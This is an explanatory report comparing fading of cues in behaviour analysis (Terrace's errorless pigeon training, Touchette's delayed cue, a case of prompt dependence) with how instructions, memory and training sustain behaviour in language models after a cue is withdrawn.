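# What happens to a behaviour when the cue that produced it is withdrawn: fading in behaviour analysis and in language models

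## Cues, control and the places a behaviour can be stored

Fading is the withdrawal, in steps, of a cue that somebody added to produce a behaviour. Behaviour analysts, who study how surroundings and consequences shape what animals and people do, have worked with it since the 1960s. A similar situation comes up with language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Suppose a user tells an assistant to answer briefly, and it answers ten questions in two sentences each. The user then deletes the instruction, but the eleventh answer is also two sentences long. It may be short because of the ten short answers still in the conversation, a note that the assistant's software saved about the user, or a change that earlier training made to the model. The eleventh question may also have needed only two sentences.

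### Terms from behaviour analysis

A cue is a stimulus or piece of text that is added to produce a behaviour and later withdrawn. Behaviour analysts call it a prompt, but this report uses "cue" because "prompt" can mean anything a user types into a language model. *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions*, an overview of treatments for autism, places the cue between an instruction and the behaviour it should produce. For example, a teacher holds up a picture of a dog, asks what it is, and adds "dog". The picture and the question are the task, and the added "dog" is the cue that the teacher eventually wants to withdraw.

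A behaviour is under the control of a stimulus if it is more or less likely when that stimulus is present. Horner, Bellamy and Colvin (1984), in *Responding in the Presence of Nontrained Stimuli*, give the example of crossing a street, which the walk light should control. A student who has learned to wait until someone else steps off the kerb will often cross at the right moment, but the other pedestrian, not the light, controls the behaviour. An observer who only counted correct crossings could miss the difference.

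Transfer of stimulus control happens when the task itself comes to produce a behaviour that a cue first produced. *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior* (Weyman, Imler and Kelly, 2024) explains this with a light switch. A dark room should lead a person to flip the switch, but if a therapist always says "Turn on the light", the sentence may control the flipping. Fading is one way to move control from the sentence to the dark. In one of the paper's procedures, the therapist shortened the prompt from "Press the button" to "Press the b", then "Press", then "P", then silence. If the steps are small enough, the learner may make few or no mistakes. This is called errorless learning, and Herbert Terrace demonstrated it with pigeons in 1963.

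Sometimes control of a behaviour never passes from the cue to the task, and the behaviour stops when the cue is withdrawn. This is called prompt dependence. Weyman and colleagues were teaching a 16-year-old girl with autism, who often injured herself when she lost access to her toys, to press a "Toys, please" button on an iPad. A therapist said the words and pointed at the button, at first immediately and then after longer and longer delays. When the cue was removed, the girl stopped asking. Glancing towards the button didn't prompt her either, so the therapists had to go back to the original cue. Weyman and colleagues later compared four treatments for the dependence, after which she asked more often on her own and the self-injury fell to zero. The study had only one participant, so it can't show how common prompt dependence is, but it does show that someone can respond correctly many times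 with a cue and still not respond without it.

### Context, memory and weights

A language model's next word depends on its context and its weights. The context is all the text in its input at that moment, including instructions and its own earlier replies. The weights are numbers inside the model that change during training but not during ordinary use.

The model keeps no record of a conversation between one reply and the next. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) explains that the surrounding software builds a new context for each reply from instructions and past messages. The paper also defines, for any message, the set of later replies that had that message in their context. In its example of a short conversation, the user's first message was in the context of all four of the model's replies, so deleting that message leaves four replies that it may have shaped.

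A deployed model can pick up a behaviour by three routes.

- **Text in the current conversation.** The short answers in the opening example are text of this kind. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that models treat their own earlier actions as examples to imitate, whether or not the actions were any good.
- **Memory stored between conversations.** The software saves a note such as "prefers short answers" and inserts it into the context next week. The weights are the same as before. The user may have forgotten the note, or never have seen it, but anyone with access to the store can read and delete it.
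- **Later training.** A developer collects replies that a model wrote under a cue and trains a model on them. Training with the cue deleted, so that the model behaves without it as it behaved with it, is called context distillation.

A model's default style is the easiest place to see how much the weights can hold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with people's judgements of their answers, gives an untuned Llama model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the name and then continues with a governor, a senator and a deadline in a law on internet gambling, as a scraped web page might. A model with the further training answers the question. It doesn't need an instruction to do so in its context, because the habit is already in the weights. This is evidence that training can put a style in the weights, but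 not that a style first produced by a cue can be stored there and persist without the cue.

### Four results of withdrawal

The simplest outcome of withdrawing a cue is that the behaviour lapses. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), experimenters told a model to keep up a persona, such as a pessimistic one, in conversations of up to 40 turns. The context held up to 8,192 tokens (word fragments), and when it was full the software discarded the oldest text first. At turn 36 the instruction was discarded and the persona collapsed. Repeating the instruction preserved the persona but filled the context by turn 23. Editing the model's weights preserved the persona without any instruction.

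At turn 36 the context should still have held many of the model's own pessimistic replies, but they did not keep the persona going. In other experiments, text left in the context sustains the behaviour. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, the experimenters started agents in a maze with good or bad example moves, then let them see only the last six steps. The examples' effect lasted through the episode, even after they had left the context. Most likely, each move imitated the ones just before it, which passed the effect along. *IHDec* (2026) also supports this mechanism. In its tests, users' requests conflicted with higher-priority instructions, and models followed those instructions less well over successive turns. The decline was smaller when the experimenters replaced the models' earlier replies with a bland filler sentence.

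The maze habit may have survived when the persona did not partly because some behaviours persist more than others. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured carry-over in conversations on six datasets and found it strongest for refusals and weakest for hallucination (stating false things as fact). The carry-over disappeared when the conversation was incoherent. A judge that scores every reply for a full persona may also be a stricter test than a maze score. Nobody has run the two tasks under the same conditions, so the reason for the difference is unsettled.

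In the third result, the model's weights store the behaviour, so it appears even in a new conversation with an empty memory, and deleting text will not remove it.

The last possibility is that **the behaviour disappears by default but returns under related cues**. Horner and colleagues describe a human parallel, a 1975 experiment by Rincover and Koegel with autistic children who had learned to follow simple spoken commands. The children had also learned, without anyone intending it, to rely on the furniture or on something about the trainer. They complied only when these cues were present, so a tester in a bare room would have concluded that they had learned nothing.

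*The Winding Road to Relapse*, a review of research on drug-seeking, describes a similar effect in animals. The animals learned in one setting to respond for a drug paired with a signal. In a second setting, responding produced only the signal, and they gradually stopped. When they returned to the first setting, they started responding again even though the drug was still missing, an effect called renewal. The parallel is imperfect because the experimenters withdrew the drug, which is a reward rather than a cue. Neither source discusses language models, and both parallels are this report's own.

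A few tests distinguish the four results. In the table, "baseline" means the rate of the behaviour in a model that never had the cue or any training on it. For the last column, that model gets the same related cue as the model being tested.

| Result | Same conversation, cue deleted | New conversation, memory off | New conversation, related cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour lapses | baseline | baseline | baseline |
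| Leftover text carries it | above baseline | baseline | baseline |
| The weights carry it | above baseline | above baseline | usually above baseline |
| Gone by default, returns under related cues | baseline | baseline | above baseline |

If the behaviour appears in a new conversation only when memory is on, it depends on a stored note. The last column needs its own baseline because a related cue may produce the behaviour in any model. "Keep it short" will shorten almost anyone's answers, so short answers under that cue are not evidence of anything that happened earlier.

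### Measuring what is left

The residue is the share of the cue's effect that is left after withdrawal:

residue = (rate after withdrawal − clean baseline) / (rate with cue − clean baseline)

The clean baseline is how often the same learner or model would show the behaviour on the same task if it had never had the cue. In an invented example, an assistant gives brief answers 5% of the time when nobody has asked for brevity, 85% when instructed to be brief, and 65% after the instruction is withdrawn. The residue is (65 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 0.75, so three quarters of the instruction's effect remains.

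A residue of 0 means the behaviour has returned to its baseline rate, and 1 means that withdrawing the cue made no difference. The residue depends heavily on that baseline. If the same assistant had given brief answers 50% of the time to begin with, the other two rates would yield (65 − 50) / (85 − 50), or about 0.43. The ratio is also noisy. With 100 answers in each of the three conditions, the 0.75 above has a standard error of about 0.07, and the error grows quickly as the cue's effect gets smaller. If the cue had no effect, the denominator is zero and the residue is undefined.

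The residue can be negative. *Spatial scaffolds or spatial dependency?*, a review of piano teaching with augmented-reality displays, distinguishes two effects that people often confuse. Dependence means that learners get markedly worse when the display is removed, while negative transfer means that they end up worse than comparable learners who never had it. Only negative transfer would give a residue below zero, and detecting it requires a comparison group. Most of the studies in the review measured only how well people played with the display on.

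The comparison is easier to arrange with models, because an experimenter can run the same weights with and without the cue. The two runs should still match in everything else, including length. Geng (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, reports that long sessions of talking or reading shift a model's stated beliefs and its behaviour. An experimenter who compares turn 40 of a cued conversation with turn 1 of a fresh one would mistake that drift for residue of the cue. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a better design in *ImplicitMemBench*. In one of their tests, a model reads either an evocative passage or a dry technical specification, goes through the same two neutral turns, and then does the same creative task, so any difference in theme comes from the passage.

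### Where the comparison with animals is loose

The first difference is speed. An animal usually learns an association over repeated trials, and the change stays in the animal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, compare the effect of context on a model to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs, and they say themselves that in models the effect is almost instant and the weights do not move. They borrow an equation from animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

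ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣVⱼ)

Here Vᵢ is how strongly cue i predicts an outcome, αᵢ is how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate, λ is the strongest prediction the outcome will support, and ΣVⱼ is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present. Vᵢ changes more when the outcome is more surprising. Zhang and colleagues treat each piece of text as a cue and use the rule to explain why a small amount of unusual text can sway a model. In an animal, however, V carries over to the next trial, while the text's effect on a model lasts only as long as the text is present. Zhang and colleagues offer the rule as an analogy and note that a full computational model is still missing, so the rule cannot yet predict a residue.

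Reward is the more disputed point. *Models Don't Get Reward*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects to the picture of a model as a dog working for biscuits. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, a separate procedure scores the model's actions and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely, but the model never receives anything. The essay compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding from the ones that do. A commenter replied that a dog's brain never gets the biscuit either, only a signal that changes the brain. Training also usually alters a single network rather than breeding from a population. The commenter's reply seems right, and a good part of the comparison between dogs and models therefore holds. The same commenter conceded that a dog remembers its training sessions and a network generally does not. This difference matters more for fading,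 because a model whose weights carry an old cue's effect may have no record of the cue to report.

The comparison works well in one respect. The essay discusses an agent that learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. In behaviour-analytic terms, the wrong stimulus had gained control, much as the other pedestrian did at the crossing.

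Of the published work that applies the psychology of learning to language models, the closest to behaviour analysis is *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026). Four models repeatedly chose which of two opponents to play at rock–paper–scissors. For 40 trials one opponent was the better choice, with a 70% chance of a win, and for the next 40 the odds were reversed. Some models had also read a rule, such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which was true only for the first 40 trials. People who have been given a rule often keep following it after it stops working. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt found the same in all four models, though to very different degrees. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 hardly adjusted, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed flexible. The experiment varied whether a model had the rule, but it did not remove the rule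 halfway through, which a test of residue would require.

In research on memory, Qin and colleagues tested 17 models on 300 short tasks, some of which required a model to pick up a habit from experience and apply it later without a reminder. In one group, the model was meant to learn to be less wordy when a user showed impatience. No model scored above 66% overall. The models learned what to avoid far less well (17.6%) than what to prefer (75.0%). The models are from the GPT-5 generation, so the scores are probably out of date. All the learning took place within a context of about 500 tokens, with no training, so it would have been lost in a new conversation.

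Other work is less closely related. *Machine Psychology* applies operant conditioning (learning from consequences) to a reasoning system that is not a language model, and *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* is about language acquisition. None of these works withdraws a cue in steps and measures what behaviour remains, so the comparison between fading and removing a model's instructions is this report's own.

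## Teaching pigeons without errors: Terrace's experiments of 1963

Herbert Terrace's pigeon experiments, the usual starting point for research on fading, contradicted a leading theory of the time. *'Errorless' Discrimination Learning and Transfer in the Mentally Retarded*, a 1971 master's thesis by Krips, traces that theory to the psychologists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence. They held that rewarded responses to a stimulus build up a tendency to respond to it, while unrewarded responses build up an inhibition against responding. On this view, an animal has to make mistakes to learn a discrimination (responding to one stimulus and not to another), because a pigeon that never pecked the wrong colour would never build up any inhibition against pecking it.

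### Red and green

In *Discrimination Learning With and Without "Errors"*, Terrace (1963) taught pigeons to peck a key (a small disc) when it glowed red but not when it glowed green. Only pecks on red could earn food, so a peck on green counted as an error.

Krips describes the four groups. Some birds saw green in their first training session, and others only after weeks of pecking at red alone. Within each set, some birds saw green as bright and for as long as red from the beginning. For the others, green was dimmer and briefer at first, and Terrace increased its brightness and duration in three phases until it differed from red only in colour.

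The birds learned without errors when Terrace introduced green early and gradually. In his second paper that year, he reported that this procedure had worked in 12 cases out of 12. Birds made errors if he introduced green late or at full strength. Krips reports that starting early was still better than starting late, and that introducing green gradually was better than introducing it abruptly. He also warns that "errorless", as Terrace used it, can mean close to perfect rather than perfect.

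The cue in this experiment was the extra difference in brightness and duration between the red and green lights, which Terrace added and then withdrew. The therapist's "Turn on the light" produced a wanted response, whereas the dim, brief green light made an unwanted one unlikely. Starting early probably mattered because a pigeon that has pecked a red key for weeks has also learned to peck the key whenever it lights up. A bird in its first session has much less of that habit to carry over to green. By the time green is as bright and as long as red, the bird has already sat through many green periods without pecking.

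### From colours to lines

In *Errorless Transfer of a Discrimination Across Two Continua*, Terrace (1963) then took birds that had learned to tell red from green without errors and taught them to peck at a vertical line but not a horizontal one. The colours now served as the cue for the new task, and he compared three ways of moving the birds from the colours to the lines.

| Method | What the bird saw | Errors on the way |
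|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch | The colours, then the lines alone | Yes |
| Superimposition | The lines on full-strength colours, then the lines alone | Yes, though the birds learned something about the lines |
| Superimposition with fading | The lines on colours that weakened until only the lines were left | No |

At the start of the fading procedure, a vertical line lay across the red key and a horizontal line across the green one. The bird had already learned the colours, so it could ignore the lines and still be right every time. Terrace then weakened the colours. While they were still easy to tell apart, the bird kept pecking correctly, now getting food in the presence of a vertical line and a slightly faded red. As the colours got weaker, the lines became the clearer difference. For part of the training, the bird could have used either the colours or the lines. If the lines had gained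 control of its pecking by the end of that period, it no longer needed the colours when they disappeared.

An abrupt switch has no such stretch, because the lines and colours never appear together. Superimposition without fading shows them together, but the colours remain a perfect guide until they vanish, so the bird has little reason to learn about the lines.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule from the previous section roughly accounts for the difference, though Terrace did not use it and this report is applying it to his experiment. Set the maximum prediction λ at 1, and suppose that earlier training has brought red's strength to 1 while the vertical line starts at 0. The gap that drives learning is then 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the line gains nothing however many trials the bird gets. Now suppose the experimenter dims red enough to cut its strength to 0.8. The gap becomes 0.2, and further trials close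 it by strengthening both the line and the dimmed red. If the two are equally noticeable, each gains 0.1, which leaves red at 0.9 and the line at 0.1. Each further dimming opens a new gap, and the line takes a growing share of it because red is getting less noticeable.

As long as the steps are small, the total stays near 1 and the bird keeps pecking. An abrupt switch drops the total from 1 to 0. The rule is a little too strict, since it predicts no learning about the lines under plain superimposition, and Terrace's birds did learn something, perhaps because red had not quite reached its maximum.

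### When fading falls short

A learner may keep using the cue until it is too faint to see. In that case, responses stay correct until nearly the last step, when accuracy drops suddenly.

Krips describes an experiment by Moore and Goldiamond that shows how easily a cue can take control of behaviour. Six preschool children saw a triangle and then had to pick the matching one from three triangles at different angles. At first only the correct triangle lit up. The experimenters then brightened the wrong ones in 17 steps until all three were equally bright, and the children learned the task. Children who began with all three triangles at full brightness guessed, but they chose correctly as soon as the experimenters introduced the brightness difference. This sudden improvement must have come from the brightness. Only correct choices at the end, when the triangles were equally bright, could show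 that the angle had taken control.

Krips's results were more mixed than Terrace's. He taught 29 children with moderate intellectual disabilities, none of whom could read, to respond to a sketch of a man but not to a sketch of a dog. In the fading group, the sketch of the dog started dim and brightened in stages over 100 trials. More children learned the task with fading than without it, but the fading group made more errors, although Krips had predicted fewer. Fading can therefore help people learn a task without preventing errors.

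Krips then replaced the sketches with the words MAN and DOG. For some children, the words faded in over the sketches and the sketches faded out. For the others, the words appeared over the sketches at full strength, and then the sketches disappeared abruptly. Fewer children failed in the fading group, but that group had also learned the original task faster, so they may just have been quicker learners.

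Researchers still use fading with pigeons. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons* (2026), pigeons learned to sort ultrasound videos of hearts with the help of an overlay that marked out regions of the image. The experimenters made the overlay 10% less opaque each time a bird scored at least 70% for three days in a row. They planned to use new videos to test any bird that reached zero opacity, and they ended data collection when every bird's performance had levelled off. The procedure used fading but was not errorless, since birds could advance while making errors on up to 30% of trials.

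Errorless fading also requires a stimulus whose strength the trainer can adjust. *Calibrating canines*, a 2024 paper on detection dogs, proposes a training odour whose concentration a handler can control. The handler can start with a strong target odour and fade the non-target smells so that the dog rarely responds to them, then use fading to move the dog on to harder targets. Explosives such as TNT give off so little odour that a handler may not be able to start with them this way.

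### Do errors cause the emotional responses?

Terrace thought that errors had lasting effects on the birds. In the first experiment, only birds that had learned with errors showed "emotional" responses to green, and the training made only these birds peck faster or sooner at red. They also occasionally pecked at green in bursts.

In the second experiment, birds that made errors on the lines later also made errors on red and green, although they had originally learned the colours without any. Their responses to the vertical line also became permanently quicker. Birds that learned the lines without errors showed neither change. The way Terrace withdrew the cue therefore affected how the birds behaved when it came back. Krips tested for a similar effect by giving the children 25 more trials with the original sketches, and found no significant difference between those who had switched abruptly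 and those who had switched by fading. His groups were small and the task was different, so this is weak evidence against Terrace's result.

Experiments in the 1970s cast more doubt on the supposed benefits. In *Extinction-Induced Aggression During Errorless Discrimination Learning*, Rilling and Caplan (1973) gave pigeons food for pecking a green key and none when the key was dark, and gradually lengthened the dark periods over the first few sessions. A restrained second pigeon was within reach. Most of the birds learned without errors, but every bird attacked its neighbour more during the dark periods than it had before training. The attacks did not decline over 45 sessions. They almost stopped when the experimenters removed the food from the green periods too, so the trigger seems to have been the loss of an expected reward rather than any mistake. *Frequency of Reinforcement as a Determinant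 of Extinction-Induced Aggression* (Rilling and Caplan, 1975), a follow-up with seven birds, examined how the frequency of food affected the attacks.

Terrace's comparison also had a problem. His errorless birds had met green early and gradually, and the birds that made errors had not, so any difference between them could have come from the errors or from the training schedule.

Kodera and Rilling (1976), in *Procedural Antecedents of Behavioral Contrast*, separated the role of errors from that of the training procedure for one of the effects, the faster pecking at the rewarded colour, which behaviour analysts call behavioural contrast. Their birds saw a green key for 60 seconds, with food available at irregular intervals averaging 30 seconds, and then a dark key for 60 seconds without food. Contrast appeared reliably after errorless training. Its size depended on how long the birds had pecked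 at green alone beforehand and how quickly the dark key was introduced, regardless of how many errors a bird had made. Contrast was greater with a red key in place of the dark one, and smaller when the green periods lasted three minutes.

Terrace had also concluded that the unrewarded colour was neutral to birds that had learned without errors, meaning they had not learned to hold back from it. An experimenter can test this by showing a trained bird a range of colours. If the bird has learned to hold back from unrewarded green, it should peck least at green and more at colours on either side. Terrace found no such dip in the birds that had learned without errors.

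Karpicke and Hearst (1975), in *Inhibitory Control and Errorless Discrimination Learning*, did find a dip in pecking at the unrewarded colour in most of their birds. They used Terrace's fading procedure, and he supplied unpublished details that helped them decide which birds to count as errorless. The main difference was that Terrace had tested his birds without food. His birds barely pecked at any colour, so the rate had no room to dip. Karpicke and Hearst kept their birds pecking by giving them food intermittently during the test. Their explanation is convincing, and it removes the main evidence that the unrewarded colour was neutral.

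None of this proves that errors are harmless, especially for people. *Ellen P. Reese* (Heward and Kimball, 2025) includes a 1991 discussion in which Reese, a behaviour analyst, recalled an experiment with men with severe disabilities. The men cursed and banged on the walls in a condition where one stimulus brought a reward and the other brought nothing. Reese had never seen serious emotional behaviour with fading, but she had not seen it in other conditions that gave learners a chance to be right either, which fits Rilling and Caplan's finding about lost rewards.

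Reese did find errors harmful when college students had to match Chinese characters, unless the instructions described errors as an opportunity to learn. She said either this instruction or something like fading could greatly improve later performance. If so, fading is not the only way to limit the harm. These are recollections from a conversation, though, and they can't separate the causes as the pigeon experiments can.

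### Is errorless learning harder to change?

One drawback of errorless teaching is the time it takes. Lindsley, a behaviour analyst, was working with patients with chronic schizophrenia when Terrace's papers appeared. In the interview *Ogden R. Lindsley*, he compared errorless teaching to walking to Chicago on your hands. He thought it was an impressive feat, but that his patients would almost never have finished a curriculum broken into such small steps. Reese liked fading for children who could not learn in other ways, but doubted that many teachers would prepare the materials themselves.

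A more serious drawback would be inflexibility. Marsh and Johnson (1968), in *Discrimination reversal following learning without "errors"*, trained pigeons with Terrace's procedure and then swapped the stimuli, so that the one that had never produced food now did. Most of the birds trained without errors never responded to the newly rewarded stimulus in five days of training.

The birds gave up the old rewarded stimulus much as a control group did. They had difficulty switching to the other stimulus because food can only strengthen a peck that happens, and, unlike birds that had made errors, they had no history of pecking it. Reinforcement learning in language models has a similar limit, because it can only strengthen replies that the model produces during training. This comparison is the report's own.

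*Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning*, a later paper, makes the effect look less general. Three pigeons learned to tell red from green by the late, full-strength method and three by the early, gradual one, which produced errorless learning in two of them. After the colours swapped roles, both groups pecked at the newly rewarded colour at about the same rate, except for one bird from the gradual group that needed much longer. The paper concludes that errorless training slows reversal, but one slow bird out of three is weak evidence for that.

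The experiments suggest that errorless training can make a reversal harder to discover, but not that it fixes the behaviour more firmly. A trainer can avoid this difficulty by using a cue for the reversal as well. Touchette did this in 1971 with three boys with severe intellectual disabilities, delaying the cue further after each correct response. The boys reversed their choices repeatedly without errors, and each reversal tended to take fewer trials than the one before.

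## Finding the moment of transfer: Touchette's delayed cue and the problem of prompt dependence

Terrace's fading moved control from colours to lines, but an observer couldn't tell when, because a pigeon earned food whether it was following the line or the fading red. In 1971 Touchette found a way to distinguish the two by keeping the cue at full strength and delaying it.

### The delayed cue

Touchette taught three boys to press a red key, then added black figures. At first, the red appeared at the same time as the figures, so a boy could ignore the figures and press red. Each correct response delayed the red by another 0.5 seconds on the next trial. After ten correct responses, a boy would see the figures for five seconds before the red showed him where to press.

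In the seconds before the red appeared, the boy had only the figures to guide him. A boy who had learned nothing about them could still be right by waiting for the red. If he pressed the correct key before it appeared, the figures had come to control his choice.

One correct early press is weak evidence of transfer, because a boy guessing between two keys will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is about 3%. The method also detects transfer a little late. Suppose a boy needs two seconds to look at the figures and press. The red won't be delayed by two seconds until he has made four correct responses, so he can't press before it appears until then, even if he learned the figures on the first trial.

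This delay in detection affects how to interpret the reversals, in which Touchette swapped the correct and incorrect figures. The boys may have needed fewer trials each time because they had learned that the figures always mattered, which would help with any later swap. They may also just have become quicker at looking and pressing, in which case they would have needed fewer trials to start responding before the red appeared, even if they learned about the figures no faster.

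In an invented example, two boys each go through 30 trials on which the red gets paler, and both respond correctly every time. The first learns the figures on trial 12, but the second never does. Their records are identical until the red disappears and the second boy starts guessing. With a delayed cue, the first boy would start pressing before the red appeared soon after trial 12. The second would still be waiting for it on trial 30, when it would come more than 14 seconds late, so his teacher would know about the problem long before withdrawing the cue.

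Delaying the cue also gives the learner a reason to stop using it, because waiting for the red means waiting longer for the reward. When the red is faded instead, a learner who relies on it gets the reward just as quickly with a pale key as with a bright one.

Steele (1977), in *Transfer of Stimulus Control By Temporal Fading*, found that delayed-cue transfer does not require the kind of inhibition that Hull and Spence thought necessary. Touchette's method might have depended on the boys having learned to hold back from the wrong key. Steele repeated an earlier delayed-cue experiment with controls for this, and participants also transferred when the background stimuli were neutral.

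### Prompting procedures

Teachers and therapists now use several procedures for giving and withdrawing cues. These procedures differ in how much help the learner gets and how soon a teacher can see that the learner no longer needs it.

| Procedure | How the teacher gives the cue | When the learner can respond without it |
|---|---|---|
| Most-to-least prompting | Starts with the most help, such as guiding the learner's hand, and moves to lighter touches and gestures | Mainly at the last step |
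| Least-to-most prompting | Waits first, then gives a small hint, and adds help only if the learner does not respond correctly | At the start of every trial |
| Progressive time delay | Gives the cue at once, then after longer and longer waits | During the wait |
| Constant time delay | Gives the cue at once for some trials, then always after the same wait, such as four seconds | During the wait |
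| Simultaneous prompting | Always gives the cue at once, and runs separate trials without it | Only on the separate trials |

Touchette's procedure was a progressive time delay in which the wait grew after each correct response. Many later versions lengthen the delay only between sessions. With least-to-most prompting, a teacher can see just as early that a learner can respond without help, but a learner who doesn't know the answer can make an error on every trial before the help arrives. Most-to-least prompting prevents more errors but, like fading, may leave the learner dependent on the lightest prompt.

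Time delay is the most common of these procedures in communication training. Dawson, Zangrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands*, reviewed 98 studies published between 2014 and 2024 in six behaviour-analytic journals. In some studies, participants received functional communication training, where they learned a request to replace harmful behaviour, as when a child learns to ask for a toy instead of hitting someone. In others, participants learned requests, which behaviour analysts call mands, simply to help them communicate. Counting each participant's course of training as one application, the reviewers found 250 applications of functional communication training and 104 of mand training.

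Time delay accounted for 68.2% of applications in functional communication training and 61.5% in mand training. Least-to-most prompting came next, at 12.4% and 21.2%, followed by most-to-least at 9.4% and 1.9%. Stimulus fading, the method closest to Terrace's, appeared in only 1.9% of mand applications. In more than a tenth of applications of each kind, the researchers didn't specify how they withdrew the cue.

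Dawson and colleagues also report how long the delays were. Their percentages for delay length seem to cover only the applications that used time delay, because they list waits of one to five seconds for 95.3% of mand applications, a larger share than used a delay at all. On that reading, 89.6% of the functional communication applications with a delay included an immediate cue, and 37.9% went on to waits of 11 to 30 seconds. No mand application had waits of that length. The review describes longer delays as more typical of mand training, but its own figures contradict this.

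An immediate cue is useful when the learner might otherwise hurt someone. A child waiting for a toy may hit or bite, and a therapist who prompts a request straight away shortens the wait. But a learner who always gets the cue at once has no opportunity to respond without it. Dawson and colleagues found that about three quarters of the applications of each kind counted more independent responding towards mastery. Roughly another 8% had a mastery standard that did not include it, so a learner could have met that standard while still relying on the cue. The rest gave no standard. Dawson and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, so their figures show which procedures researchers choose, not which work best.

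### When the learner waits for the cue

The boys in Touchette's experiment responded before the cue, but the girl with the iPad in the study by Weyman and colleagues often did not. Her therapists started with no delay, then used a delay of one second, and then repeatedly multiplied the delay by 1.5 and rounded it, which gives waits of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 18 seconds. She sometimes asked before the cue, but never in the last eight sessions of this training.

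She had made no independent requests before the training, and her rate without the cue was again zero at the end, so the training left no residue.

She also made fewer prompted requests as the delay grew, but the longer waits account for part of that decline. Each request gave her 30 seconds with the toys, and a session lasted five minutes. If the clock kept running while she played, she could make at most ten prompted requests in a session with an immediate cue and six with an 18-second delay, so her rate would have fallen even if she had answered every cue. The independent requests are better evidence of dependence, because nothing in the schedule stopped her from asking before the cue.

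To compare their four treatments, Weyman and colleagues ran rounds of sessions, with one session of each treatment per round, in a new random order each time. The therapist wore a different-coloured shirt for each treatment to help the girl tell them apart. In three of the treatments, the girl had 15 seconds to ask on her own before the therapist stepped in. In the fourth, called an extended response interval, the therapist never gave a cue. The rates in the table are averages per minute.

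| Treatment | What the therapist did | Independent requests | Prompted requests | Self-injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended response interval | Waited, with no cue | 0.3 | none | 1.4 |
| Differential reinforcement | Gave toys and attention for an independent request, but only toys for a prompted one | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Full physical prompt | Guided her finger to the button after 15 seconds | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
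| Vocal prompt fading | Shortened "Press the button" until nothing was left | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Physical guidance had the highest average. Weyman and colleagues tried it because an earlier assessment had found that the girl sometimes hurt herself to avoid social contact. They expected her to press the button herself so that nobody would take hold of her finger. If that is why it worked, the treatment made the cue unpleasant enough to avoid, and it might do much less for someone who likes being helped. Given the assessment, attention was an odd bonus to offer her, yet she asked fairly often in the sessions that included it.

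The averages can't show which treatment worked. Independent requests increased from session 47 under physical guidance and from session 48 when the therapist gave no cue. She probably learned to ask in one kind of session and then did it in the others, despite the shirts. Weyman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that alternating treatments may have been the wrong design when all of them taught the same response. A cleaner test would give different treatments to different people, or use each treatment to teach a different request.

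She also hurt herself more often during the treatment comparison. Self-injury had occurred only in the last session of the earlier training, but during the comparison it averaged between 0.7 and 1.4 times a minute. She wore a helmet for most of the study, and nobody knows how it affected her behaviour. Teaching her to ask without help meant leaving her without her toys for longer, and she hurt herself when she didn't have them.

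The later phases are more convincing. With no cues from the therapist, she asked often and seldom hurt herself, except in a few sessions. The therapists then went back to giving her the toys when she hurt herself. Self-injury rose again, but she kept asking at a high rate. When they stopped rewarding self-injury, it fell to zero and the requests continued. By this point the requests no longer depended on the therapist's spoken or physical prompts.

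Her "independent" requests may not have been completely free of cues, though. They were requests she made before the therapist prompted her during the session, but before each training and treatment session a therapist told her, "If you want your toys, you can press, toys please". That sentence can't have been enough to make her ask, since she had heard it throughout the earlier training and still stopped asking. It could still have helped later on, and only sessions without it would show whether it did.

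Other people have responded best to other treatments. Weyman and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Gorgan and Kodak with three participants who could do tasks such as laundry or cleaning a bathroom, but only after a prompt. Waiting without a cue worked best for one, and better rewards for independent responses worked best for another. For the third, waiting and fading a spoken cue worked equally well. A therapist would probably have to try more than one treatment, keeping the tasks separate so that progress on one isn't mistaken for progress on another.

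The choice of response may also matter. Ringdahl and colleagues found that communication training reduced harmful behaviour more when it used a request the learner could already make after a spoken prompt than when it used one that needed demonstration or physical guidance. Falcomata and colleagues later found mixed results, with the easier request sometimes no better than the harder one.

### When something unexpected takes over

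A behaviour can also outlast its cue because something the teacher didn't plan has taken control. Tiger and Hanley (2005), in *An Example of Discovery Research Involving the Transfer of Stimulus Control*, set out to teach preschool children when to ask an adult for attention. The experimenter alternated between periods of responding to requests and periods of not responding, with signals marking each. The children learned to ask at the right times.

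The experimenters then removed the signals and changed nothing else. The children kept asking mostly at the right times, with "only modest disruption". If the signals had been their only guide, they should have started asking equally often in both kinds of period.

Further tests suggested that control had passed from the signals to the delivery of attention. A child can ask once, then keep asking if the adult responds or stop for a while if not. In an invented example, attention is available for one minute and unavailable for the next. With signals, the child asks six times in the first minute and not at all in the second. Without them, the child might still ask six times in the first minute, and once or twice in the second to check. At least three quarters of the requests would still come when attention is available, although the child is now relying on the adult's response instead of the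 signals.

The children did not need to remember the signals or the length of the periods, because the adult's responses showed them again each time which kind of period they were in. The earlier training still mattered. Tiger and Hanley reproduced its effect on later unsignalled periods with two more participants, switching back and forth between conditions. The signals may have taught the children that there were good and bad times to ask, after which an answer or a silence was enough to tell them which it was. Two participants are too few to show how many children would learn this.

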